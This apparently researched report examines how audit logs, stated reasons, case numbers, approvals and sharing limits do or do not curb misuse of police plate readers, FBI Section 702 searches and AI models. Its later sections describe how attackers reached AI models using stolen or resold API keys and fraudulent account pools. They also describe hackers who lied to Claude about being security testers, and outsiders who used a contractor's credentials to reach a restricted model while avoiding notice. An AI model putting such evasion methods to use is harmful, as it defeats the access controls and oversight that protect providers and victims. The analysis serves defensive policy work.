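| 0.01% | 46 | 12 | 80% |

The table is optimistic because it keeps detection at 80% throughout. Systems usually reduce false alarms by ignoring weaker signs of misuse, which makes them miss more of it. Atlanta's audit flagged only 79 searches, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.07%, even if all 79 turn out to be proper. We cannot tell from the number of flags whether the audit was accurate or overlooked most misuse.

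If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, one person could clear 1,200 in about 15 weeks, which is a manageable workload. The greater danger is that a supervisor, tired after hearing 25 innocent explanations in a row, may accept a guilty officer's excuse.

A larger share of flags are correct when a system judges each person's whole record instead of single searches. An estimated 2,000 people had access to Atlanta's plate readers in November 2026, according to Abusaid's *Atlanta City Council members still wary of Atlanta’s surveillance tech* (2026). Suppose ten of them misuse that access, and the system again detects 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag eight misusers and about 20 innocent people, so more than a quarter of the flags would be correct, and a supervisor could investigate all 28 people properly.

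This method is less likely to catch misuse by officers who search rarely. An officer who looks up a new neighbour once leaves no pattern, unlike one who looks up the same plate hundreds of times at night. In 1993, a computer security expert told Ekstrand that a detection system the FBI was planning would probably catch repeated or blatant violations but miss occasional misuse by an insider. That is still broadly true of software that relies on search patterns alone.

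### Asking for an explanation instead of a pattern

Hospitals have a similar problem, since staff can open the records of neighbours, colleagues or celebrities. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that searched the hospital's other data for a reason for each access, whereas the usual approach was to look for odd behaviour. For example, an appointment with a doctor explains why that doctor opened the patient's record. The software could also learn common types of explanation from the data and group staff who treat the same patients.

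In a test on records from the University of Michigan Health System, the software could explain over 94% of accesses, so auditors could concentrate on the rest. Because the software checks each access separately, it can catch a person who snoops only once, as long as nothing else in the data connects that person with the patient.

A police department could try something similar by linking a search to a stolen car report, an emergency call or a case assigned to the officer. But police work produces fewer such links than medicine does. An officer may search for a car because it drove past a burgled house twice, before anyone has opened a case. Even if the software explained 94% of Atlanta's searches, almost 7,000 would remain for someone to check.

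A connection can also be real without justifying the search. Peggy Bell, who ran Delaware's criminal justice information system, told the Associated Press that no system could stop an officer from looking up an ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might come into contact with the police. Similarly, a nurse may be on duty in the ward where her former husband is a patient. The method clears routine searches quickly, but it can also clear an improper search by someone with a plausible connection to the target.

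It would be even harder to apply to an AI model, because the provider has no appointment book linking the user to the task.

### Whether users expect to be caught

Some people keep misusing a database even when they know they are being watched. In New Zealand, police found that an officer had made more than 38,500 database searches in 21 months, about 60 a day, including some 7,000 while off duty. He looked up his partner, neighbours, people he had seen on social media and gang members he had no reason to investigate. He scrolled through the database for long periods as if it were a social media app. According to *Police investigation into misuse of database* (2024), a summary by the country's Independent Police Conduct Authority, he continued even after police told him he was under investigation. He said personal problems had made him lose control, and he resigned before police could dismiss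 him.

The current sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, told The Washington Post that his predecessor had searched for his own wife's car several times a day in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the attorney general. The former sheriff said he was testing the system's reliability, and he faced no charges. Steffman had texted his former girlfriend that he had looked her up on Flock, which suggests he did not fear the log.

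Such cases show that logs do not deter everyone, but they cannot show how many officers decided against a search, since those officers leave no entry. Other officers may not believe that anyone checks the logs. One Florida officer lost his job after an internal investigation found 192 inappropriate Flock searches. He told The Washington Post that nearly everyone in his department misused the system and that the department did not audit it enough. His former chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. The officer had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but if his colleagues also thought the audits were inadequate, the log could not have deterred them much.

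Florida requires users of its driver database to acknowledge a warning before opening it and to choose one of 34 purposes for each search, to make the risk of misuse plain. Gordon (2022), in *The Effect of General Deterrence Variables on Oversight*, cited a Tampa television station's finding of more than 900 violations between 2015 and 2020. There might have been more without the warnings. The consequences were also not very frightening, since only two of the officers involved faced criminal punishment.

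Gordon surveyed 86 people who oversaw access to the database at Florida police agencies. Those whose agencies had standard procedures and acceptable use policies tended to rate their oversight as more effective. He found no statistically significant link between these ratings and ethics training or disciplinary procedures. But the respondents were rating their own work, so the survey is poor evidence about how often their colleagues misused the database.

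The best evidence that responding to detected misuse can change behaviour comes from another hospital study, a controlled trial that Jiang, Culbertson and Bai published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2022. A monitoring system had detected 444 employees of a large academic medical centre opening patient records without authorisation. The hospital e-mailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned employees, about 2%, did it again, compared with 90 of the others, or 40%.

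That is a very large difference for an intervention as simple as an e-mail, but the trial was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in some way that affected the result. It also measured only repeat offences among people the system had already caught. It did not test whether warning all staff would prevent first offences, or whether anyone who received the e-mail learned to snoop in ways the software would miss.

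The results may not carry over fully to the police. A receptionist who opens a colleague's file out of curiosity may stop once someone notices, but a man stalking a former partner has a stronger motive. Still, many police violations begin with curiosity. The Associated Press described a Miami-Dade officer who admitted looking up dozens of officers and celebrities, including LeBron James. Sending an officer like that an early message seems worth trying, and it may also deter some who would have gone further.

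The trial also suggests that responding quickly to misuse matters more than logging it quickly. The hospital's computers recorded both groups of employees equally well, but only the warned group was told that they had been seen. Four in ten of the unwarned employees offended again.

Random questioning could reach people who search only once. After several scandals, Miami-Dade police introduced quarterly audits in which they could ask randomly chosen officers to explain their searches. Officers who make few searches can still be picked. If the department asks about one search in 200, a single improper search has only a 0.5% chance of being chosen, while an officer who makes 600 improper searches has about a 95% chance of being asked about at least one. This works only if the person asking is independent of the officer, and nobody at Braselton's police department was in a good position to question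 the chief.

### Measuring the missing numbers

The base rate of improper searches is the easiest of the unknowns to measure. An independent auditor could draw searches at random, whether or not software had flagged them, and compare each with its case file. If 0.05% of searches are improper, a sample of 6,000 would contain three on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Checking the sample at five minutes per search would take 500 hours. The auditor would also need to interview some officers, because a false reason can look convincing on paper.

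To measure detection, testers could stage improper searches. With permission from someone above the department's own reviewers, an officer could repeatedly look up a volunteer's car and give a vague reason. The testers would record how many searches the software flagged, how many a supervisor investigated and how long it took. Departments could also publish what happened to real flags. A final account of Atlanta's 79 would help, especially if it explained how the team chose them.

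Deterrence is the hardest to test, because if fewer officers are caught, they may be misusing the system less or hiding it better. Researchers would have to compare random samples of searches from departments with and without a given safeguard. Even if a warning halved misuse from 0.05% to 0.025%, samples of 40,000 searches from each group would contain only about 20 and 10 cases, a difference that could still be due to chance. Researchers would therefore need to include many departments and read a very large number of searches.

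Flock could make such a study possible by introducing its compulsory tools to departments in a random order, so that researchers could compare departments that have the tools with those still waiting. If Audit Assistance becomes compulsory by the end of 2026 as planned, there will soon be no similar departments left without it.

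## Do rules applied before a search or request hold?

Checking logs after a search misses much misuse and catches the rest late, so many reformers want rules that apply before the search runs. An officer may have to state a reason, enter a case number or get a second person's approval, and an operator may limit who can search its data. These rules differ in how much they depend on the searcher's honesty.

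### Stated reasons

A reason field relies on the searcher's honesty, because the person who wants the search also writes the justification. Cristian Morales, a police officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to a criminal complaint described by The Washington Post, Morales admitted searching for her car and labelling the searches as "welfare" checks. A supervisor reading those entries would have seen an ordinary police task. Prosecutors charged Morales in January 2026 with misconduct in public office, and he has pleaded not guilty.

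Other officers give a reason that is probably true but that their department might not want to defend in public. EFF searched the logs of millions of Flock searches for such reasons. Besides the school residency checks in Buford, Georgia, it found 35 such checks by police in Delhi Township, Ohio, over three months in 2025. The police said they were investigating families suspected of lying on a form, which can be a felony. They promised to document such searches better, but did not tell EFF what evidence an officer needed to make one. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, a former police chief had told the press that the cameras helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence". Police there recorded searches for residency checks, job applicants and noise complaints.

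In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies ran hundreds of searches with slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in the reason field between June 2024 and October 2025, many without mentioning a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered a slur six times while using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together, so they may have been looking for a whole group of travellers.

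Many of these searches ran across the cameras of 1,000 or more other departments, each of which could see the stated reason in its own log. EFF found no sign that any of them had objected. Requiring officers to write a reason does little to restrain them if nobody reads it.

The departments EFF contacted mostly treated the problem as one of wording. Sacramento reminded its staff to be careful about how they recorded reasons. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had run more than 150 such searches, defended them, saying its detectives had to use the terms other agencies had already attached to their cases. A police representative in Irvine, California, suggested using a case number or a different term.

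Irvine's suggestion would make the searches easier for a supervisor to check but harder for outsiders to find. EFF found the searches because officers had typed the offensive words. If the log had contained only case numbers, EFF would have needed the case files, which police rarely release. A department that wants both kinds of scrutiny should require a case number as well as a reason.

### Case numbers

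Police seem to enter a case number for few searches when it is optional. DeFlock Joplin, an advocacy group in Missouri, obtained its local police department's logs and told The Washington Post that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "drugs". Fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the newspaper that requiring a case number would "make lying harder and detection easier", at least in a department that cares enough to check.

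How much harder depends on what the software does with the number. A free-text box stores whatever the officer types, but a system connected to the department's case files could check the number, and each further check would stop another kind of false entry.

| What the software checks | What this stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains something | Blank entries | Nonsense, or a false "welfare" check |
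| The number has the right format | Words instead of a number | An invented number |
| The number exists in the department's records | Invented numbers | A real number from somebody else's case |
| The case is open and assigned to the officer | Closed cases and other officers' cases | A personal search filed under the officer's own open case |
| The car appears in the case file | Most searches for unrelated cars | A car that the officer adds to the file first |

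The Utah detective who entered the number of a closed case would have passed the third check, but the fourth would have stopped him. Flock plans to take case codes from each department's own records system, so they should involve at least the third check. It is unclear whether the software will also check the officer and the car.

The last check would be the strictest and the most annoying. A detective who hears that a red pickup was parked near a burglary would have to write this in the case file before searching for the truck, which might take a minute. An officer who wanted to look up a former partner would have to put a false statement in a file that a prosecutor or defence lawyer might later read, which is riskier than typing "investigation" in a box.

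Even this check has limits in a shared network. When an outside officer searches a city's cameras, the city cannot open that officer's case files, so it has to trust the outside department to match the search to a case. A police chief who controls both the case files and the searches could create a case to justify his own search. Someone else would have to approve the search to prevent that.

### The FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data

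The FBI provides the best-documented test of approval by a second person. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. This includes their messages with Americans. The FBI receives a small part of the collection and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, based on specific facts and designed to avoid retrieving unrelated information.

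For years the FBI broke these rules on a large scale. Its staff searched for people arrested during protests in 2020, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court that supervises the programme objected repeatedly, and the FBI changed its rules in stages between 2019 and 2024. The table summarises the history given in a review by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025).

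| | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Searches included Section 702 data unless the user opted out | Searches exclude it unless the user opts in (mid-2021) |
| Reason for a search about an American | None, then a choice from a menu (2019) | Free text (late 2021), entered before the search runs (September 2023) |
| Batches of many searches at once | No approval | A lawyer approves batches of 100 or more (June 2021), then all batches (September 2023) |
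| Politicians, journalists and similar people | No special approval | The FBI's deputy director approves (March 2022) |
| Any other American | No approval | A supervisor or lawyer approves, except in emergencies (April 2024) |
| Searches only for evidence of a crime | Allowed | Banned, with narrow exceptions (April 2024) |

Congress wrote most of these rules into law in April 2024 and added the last two. The FBI went further than the law required by allowing only lawyers to approve ordinary searches about Americans.

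The FBI replaced its menu of stock reasons with a free-text field because the court doubted that picking a stock phrase could show why a particular search was justified. Some staff had found ways to read the results without entering a reason, so the FBI later had to require one before the search ran, which made this impossible.

Flock and the FBI both have a box for the reason for a search, but at the FBI, lawyers read what is entered. Since April 2024, a lawyer has had to approve the facts behind a search about an American before it is run, and lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division have reviewed every search that the FBI labels as being about an American. An FBI agent who gives "investigation" as the reason should expect a question about it.

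### What the FBI's numbers count

The official counts fell sharply. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) published the most recent counts, and the Inspector General's review reproduces the earlier ones.

| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
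| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count unique search terms. If ten agents search for the same email address, it counts once, but a person with a phone number and three email addresses can count four times. Batches raise the figure, because if one of 50 terms in a batch belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Most of the jump in 2021 came from batches in a single investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure.

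An older method counted every search, including repeats. It gave up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Some published comparisons exaggerate the fall from 2022 to 2023 because they use the old method for 2022 and the new one for 2023. That makes the fall look like more than 70%, but it was 52% with the same method for both years. Every row in the table uses the same method, so the change in counting does not explain the fall shown there.

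A more serious gap in the counts came from a filter in the FBI's main search system. It let users pick a person from a list of those in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. Justice Department lawyers learned of this in August 2024 and concluded that it was a search under the law, but the system had not recorded it as one. Users had not had to give a reason or get a lawyer's approval. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts.

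Just Security rightly argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. Earlier years may be affected too. The Justice Department's lawyers thought most of the filtered searches would have met the legal standard if the original search did, because each one only narrowed the original results, but they had no records to check this against.

Filters may still be a problem. In March 2026, the court allowed the programme to continue for another year but objected to tools agencies had built to process messages, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The public cannot read the ruling. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the legal deadline for releasing it had passed. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the ruling. Congress let the law behind the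 programme lapse in June, so the programme now depends on the court's order.

### How much of the fall the rules explain

Changing the default probably had the largest effect. Before mid-2021, agents who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they remembered to exclude it, and many did not know this. The court compared three months after the change with three months earlier that year and found a "precipitous decline", for which it could see no other explanation. But the rule for large batches began at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

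The hackers' case makes 2021 a poor starting point. Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly count fell by about 847,000, and 87% of that drop had happened by November 2022. Most of the drop came before the FBI required a lawyer's approval for ordinary searches about Americans.

The FBI's pace of searching had already fallen by at least three-quarters before the 2024 law took effect, although the law's supporters cite the drop from 57,094 to 5,518 in its favour. The law took effect on 20 April 2024, more than 20 weeks into the counting year. At the previous year's average pace, the FBI would have reached about 22,000 by then, but it recorded only 5,518 in the whole year. The changes of 2023 are more likely causes. That June, the FBI introduced penalties for careless searches. In September, it began requiring approval for all batch searches and removed Section 702 data from a popular system that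 searched many databases at once.

The law may have kept the number low, and approval seems to have made searches more accurate. Justice Department lawyers found that about 9.4% of the searches they reviewed in samples from 2021 failed the legal standard. The figure was 3.1% for 2022 and under 1% for the year after the law passed. A fall in volume alone would not explain this decline, since the share of bad searches could have stayed the same.

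The evidence is strongest for searches run in batches, tens of thousands of which were improper between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve every batch, the Justice Department reviewed all the batches and found two searches that failed the standard. But agents were also running far fewer batches, with 29 approved between September 2023 and May 2025, compared with 153 in nine months of 2022.

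Fewer searches may also mean that agents are missing threats. Some FBI and Justice Department employees told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues avoided proper searches because of the paperwork, the repeated audits and the fear of "FISA jail", their name for the penalties. None of the interviewees who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that in 2026 the government's privacy board thought the rules were deterring unnecessary searches but worried that they were also deterring proper ones. The Inspector General found that nobody had analysed why the number of searches fell.

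### Violations that remained

In the year after the law passed, the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches labelled as being about Americans. This number is higher than the official yearly count because it includes repeats. They found 127 violations, or 1.4%. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard:

- In 37, the user had mistyped the search term.
- In 13, the user had searched more broadly than the lawyer had approved.
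- In 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

Most of the others met the standard but lacked a required approval. Nearly half of the 49 searches that skipped the newly required approval from a lawyer happened in the first two months, which suggests that staff were still learning the rule.

Approval applies to a request on a form, and the user then has to enter the approved term in the search system. The FBI's system was too old to carry the term across automatically, so a typing error could make the search differ from the approved request.

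The rule also depends on a label that the user chooses. If an agent marks an American as a foreigner, the system doesn't require a lawyer's approval. In reviews of more than 11,000 searches marked as about foreigners, the lawyers found 66 that were about Americans, or 0.6%. One person who had relied on outdated guidance made 37 of them. These look like mistakes, but someone who wanted to avoid the lawyer's review could mislabel a search deliberately.

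It is also unclear how often approvers refuse requests. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, said he had rejected several sensitive ones, partly because agents could get the information in less intrusive ways. The FBI kept no record of the rejections. When the Inspector General recommended keeping one, the FBI replied that doing so would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Without a record, outsiders cannot tell whether approvers stop bad searches or approve nearly everything.

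Requiring approval would be harder for licence plate searches. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the Section 702 data in the year after the law passed, averaging around four to six reviewed searches about Americans each. Atlanta's police made roughly 60 Flock searches per person with access in the first part of 2026, so the city would need several full-time lawyers to approve them all. Requiring approval only for repeated searches of one plate, or for searches outside the state, would be more practical. It would take less work than the warrants that civil liberties groups want, but would be less independent.

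### Limits on who can search whose data

A limit on sharing does not depend on the reason an officer enters for a search. If a city has not shared its cameras with a federal agency, the agency's search should return nothing from them. But the software has not always complied with the law or the city's policy.

Since 2024, Illinois law has barred police from sharing licence plate data for investigations into abortion or a person's immigration status, and has required agencies from other states to promise in writing not to use it for those purposes. In May 2025, an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman using cameras across the country, including some in Illinois. 404 Media reported that the logged reason was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family had feared for her safety. Whatever the officer's purpose, the software allowed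 the search to include Illinois cameras when the logged reason should have prevented it.

The keyword filter that Flock added for Illinois cameras the following month would have stopped the Texas search as worded, but not if the officer had typed "missing person" or "investigation" instead. By blocking honest descriptions, the filter gives officers a reason to choose such words, which may make the log less informative than before.

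US Customs and Border Protection gained access to Illinois cameras in a different way, through the Flock pilot programme that the state audit uncovered. Flock's system did not yet list federal agencies as a separate type of user, so a local administrator had no simple way to exclude them all. Flock later paused its federal pilots. The failure was mainly in Flock's arrangements, and local police could not have fully prevented it by choosing different default settings.

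Default settings mattered more in Mountain View, California. The city's policy allowed searches only by agencies that its police department had approved, and state law barred searches by federal agencies. But the department announced in early 2026 that federal agencies had searched data from its first Flock camera between August and November 2024. It said Flock had turned on the nationwide search setting without its permission or knowledge. A statewide setting, which stayed on until January 2026, had also let Californian agencies search the city's camera data without an agreement with the city. The police chief switched off all the cameras in February, and the city council then voted to end the contract.

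Mountain View broke its own sensible rule for well over a year because the rule was written in a policy document but not enforced by the software's settings. The police could have discovered this by comparing their list of approved partners with the list of agencies that could search. A provider could run this comparison automatically for every customer and refuse to turn on wider sharing until a named administrator agreed.

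The FBI's experience supports restricting searches by default. Its staff could always have excluded Section 702 data, just as a police administrator can turn off nationwide sharing. The search numbers changed when staff had to opt in to the wider search instead of opting out. But even a correct setting can't stop a local officer who has access from running a search for a federal agent who doesn't.

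### When exceptions become routine

Nearly all these rules have an exception for emergencies. A doctor treating an unconscious patient, for example, cannot wait for permission to read the patient's records. Many hospitals therefore let staff override the normal limits if they give a reason, a feature often called "break the glass".

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one month of access logs from a Norwegian hospital system with such an override. About 43% of users had used it, and they had opened the records of about 54% of the patients that way. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the override was used too often to count as an exception. The log was also too large to audit, and many of the reasons users gave for the override were stock phrases or useless to an auditor.

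The normal permissions did not fit how people worked, so staff who moved between wards or covered for colleagues needed the override to do their jobs. Its use by nearly half the staff therefore doesn't mean that they were snooping. But with so many overrides, one more by a snooper would attract no attention.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. These are warnings rather than access limits, but the lesson is similar. People learn to click past a system that interrupts them too often for no good reason.

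The FBI has avoided this so far. Between March 2022 and May 2025, its staff ran three emergency batches without prior approval and 243 with it. In the year to November 2025, they ran none without approval, according to ODNI. The FBI rarely uses batches, and Justice Department lawyers check each one, so an agent who invented an emergency would have to explain it to someone outside the FBI.

Flock's case codes will be more like the hospital's override. Police make far more searches, and many begin before anyone has opened a case. If an officer on patrol can't get a case number quickly, the emergency option will be the easiest way to do ordinary work. A department could review every search that skips the code if only 2% do, but if 40% do, the rule doesn't fit its work and it should change how it issues numbers.

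### A use declared at sign-up

The nearest AI equivalent of a reason field is the description of intended use that some providers require before giving access. A reason field covers a single search, but a security firm may describe its intended use once and then send a million requests without restating it.

In the early years of its programming interface, OpenAI checked such descriptions widely by requiring developers to submit their products for review before launching them to the public. It dropped this requirement in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made the change possible. That decision suggests the company found reviews hard to keep up as its customers multiplied, or thought them less useful than monitoring what customers did. OpenAI did not publish figures on how many harmful products the reviews had stopped.

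Some users lie about their purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had told Claude they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity company and were testing defences. They made this claim in their prompts, but the same lie on an application form would have gone undetected unless someone checked it.

The vetted access programmes of 2026 check more, including identity and professional credentials. These checks are better at establishing who applicants are than at predicting what they will do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many approved users later departed from their declared purpose, so there seems to be no figure comparable to the FBI's 1.4%.

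An AI provider could adapt the practice of matching a plate to a case file. Before testing a client's computers, a security firm normally gets written permission that lists the systems and the dates. The firm could register that list with the provider, whose software would compare it with the addresses in the firm's requests and flag any request to attack an unlisted system. The firm could forge the permission, so the provider would need to check with some clients. The method would not work for tasks without an identifiable target, such as a question about how a virus spreads.

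### Evidence that would settle the question

Counting searches before and after a new rule is not enough to tell whether the rule works. If Flock searches fall by half after case codes become compulsory, officers may have stopped making improper searches, useful ones or both. The FBI's figures leave the same uncertainty.

To resolve this, reviewers would have to look for searches that should have happened. The Justice Department could choose closed FBI investigations at random, some from before a rule and some from after, and ask experienced analysts which searches agents should have run. If agents ran 90% of those searches before the rule and 60% after it, the FBI would be losing useful information because of the rule. If the share stayed the same while the total number of searches fell, the lost searches were probably unnecessary.

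With permission, a tester could check what the controls can stop by entering an invented case number, a closed case and another officer's case, and then asking an approver to authorise a search supported by too few facts. Departments and the FBI would also need to record every request that an approver refused, sent back or narrowed. An approval rate of 99.9% could mean that staff request only proper searches, but if approvers also passed most of the testers' bad requests, it is more likely that they were not reading the requests.

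Sharing limits are simpler to test. An outside agency that should have no access could try each month to find a test car in a city's data, and the city would know within a day whether its settings matched its policy.

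## Can anyone tell who is behind a request?

A city can bar federal agents from searching its cameras, and an AI company can reserve a model for approved testers, but neither can enforce its rule without knowing who is asking. Their systems check only whether the account is valid. The audit log then records that account, and anyone who reads the log later will tend to assume that the account's owner made the request. Even if the log is complete and accurate, this assumption can lead an investigator to the wrong person. It is wrong if officers share a login, if someone uses an account that a department left open after its owner resigned, or if someone steals or resells access. It is misleading if an officer runs a search as a favour for someone else.

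### Police accounts

In August 2025, 404 Media reported that an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had used the Flock password of a police officer in Palos Heights, Illinois. The agent was looking for someone suspected of an immigration violation, and the officer reportedly did not know about the search. An auditor who found the search in the log would have questioned the officer first.

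A favour is harder to detect because the officer named in the log did run the search. In May 2025, 404 Media reported more than 4,000 Flock lookups that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Some were informal favours. The log of such a search shows a local officer's account, even if the result is for someone at an agency that the city has excluded.

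Like EFF's counts, this figure depends on what officers typed in the reason field, so it could be too low or too high. Flock could add a field for the name of whoever asked for the search, which would help at least when officers fill it in honestly.

An account can also stay active after its user leaves the job it was issued for. The former employee of the Effingham County sheriff's office in Georgia who allegedly kept using its Flock system had become an investigator for a district attorney, according to Croft. He faces charges that include stalking, computer invasion of privacy and misuse of the plate reader system. If the allegations are true, the log of his searches belonged to the sheriff's office, which no longer supervised him, and his new employer would not normally have had access to it.

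A department could prevent this by connecting its Flock accounts to its staff records, so that an account closes when its owner leaves. But this wouldn't work for joint task force members employed by another department, such as the former Polk County officer accused of misusing the Cedartown police department's account.

### Stolen AI keys

An API key works for whoever holds it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives several examples of how thieves use stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it, took victims' AI keys from the victims' software vendors. One attacker then used a stolen key against other organisations for roughly three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an online identity service and continuing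 to attack a charity that the group had already breached.

Attackers can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at its owner's expense. Anthropic points out that a stolen key also hides the attackers, since the activity appears to come from the owner. The provider therefore first suspects the owner, who is also a victim. The provider can stop the attack by suspending the account immediately, but this also cuts off an innocent firm and its customers. If it writes to the firm first, the attack can continue until somebody replies.

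In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and news organisations, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. An owner who checks only the monthly bill could miss the extra use, especially if the firm already uses the model heavily.

Anthropic reports that all the stolen keys came from customers' systems and that the attackers did not compromise its own. Customers often expose keys by accident, for example by leaving them in public code or inside a phone app. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. A provider with thousands of operators should probably assume that at least one operator's key is exposed at any time.

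Criminals can also get around many organisations' logins by breaking into a company that serves them all. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker exploited a flaw in a software vendor's system and took data from thousands of its customers. The attacker used Claude to understand the system and to create access tokens, which software accepts in place of a password. In a breach of another vendor, thieves took data from roughly 200 customer organisations. Even perfect password security at these customers would not have prevented the thefts.

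### Resold access

Some thieves sell access instead of using it themselves. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of stealing customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and reselling access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, it named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Any images made with a customer's stolen key would have appeared under that customer's account.

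People who buy cheap access may become victims too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised discounted access to Claude but sent buyers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole buyers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

An account can conceal many people even if nobody has stolen it. Anthropic found one that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used it to write a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work, which could have served medical research as well as harmful purposes.

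This case complicates the argument for keeping more data, because most of the account's history came from other people. A reviewer who didn't know about the resale might have read the whole history as one person's and tried to work out that person's intentions.

### One company behind thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly training on Claude's answers without permission. It attributes the largest campaign, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

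Alibaba allegedly used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. Investigators who traced a single account could therefore find several companies behind it, and each company used many accounts.

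Each average in the table is Anthropic's count of exchanges divided by its count of accounts. The averages are rough, and they hold only if the listed accounts produced all the listed exchanges.

| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3 million in ten days | About 1,100 |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | About 860 |
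| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A thousand requests a day might look odd from a personal account, but a small firm with an AI product could easily send that many. Six a day would look like casual use. At that rate, it is possible that no single Moonshot account looked suspicious, and Anthropic had to discover that the accounts were connected.

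Anthropic looks for irregular activity that connects accounts to a reselling network, then tries to identify the organisation behind it. It says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its counts against the original traffic.

The Moonshot row counts requests from the company's own customers, which Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude. The customers apparently thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One was analysing footage of a single person from a surveillance camera archive in Chengdu, and Anthropic judged that this customer probably had links to the Chinese military. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so the text of the request was a better guide to the end user than the account was. This supports letting providers read requests, but it also shows how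 much they can learn about people who never agreed to deal with them.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. This should make fake accounts more expensive, but an identity check only confirms who was present at the time. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions.

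### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access seems very likely to have been real.

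Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside contractor used. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had so far found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

The account of how the group got in comes from Bloomberg's reporting. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group located the model with the help of information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. It reportedly used Mythos regularly but avoided offensive hacking tasks so that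 nobody would notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

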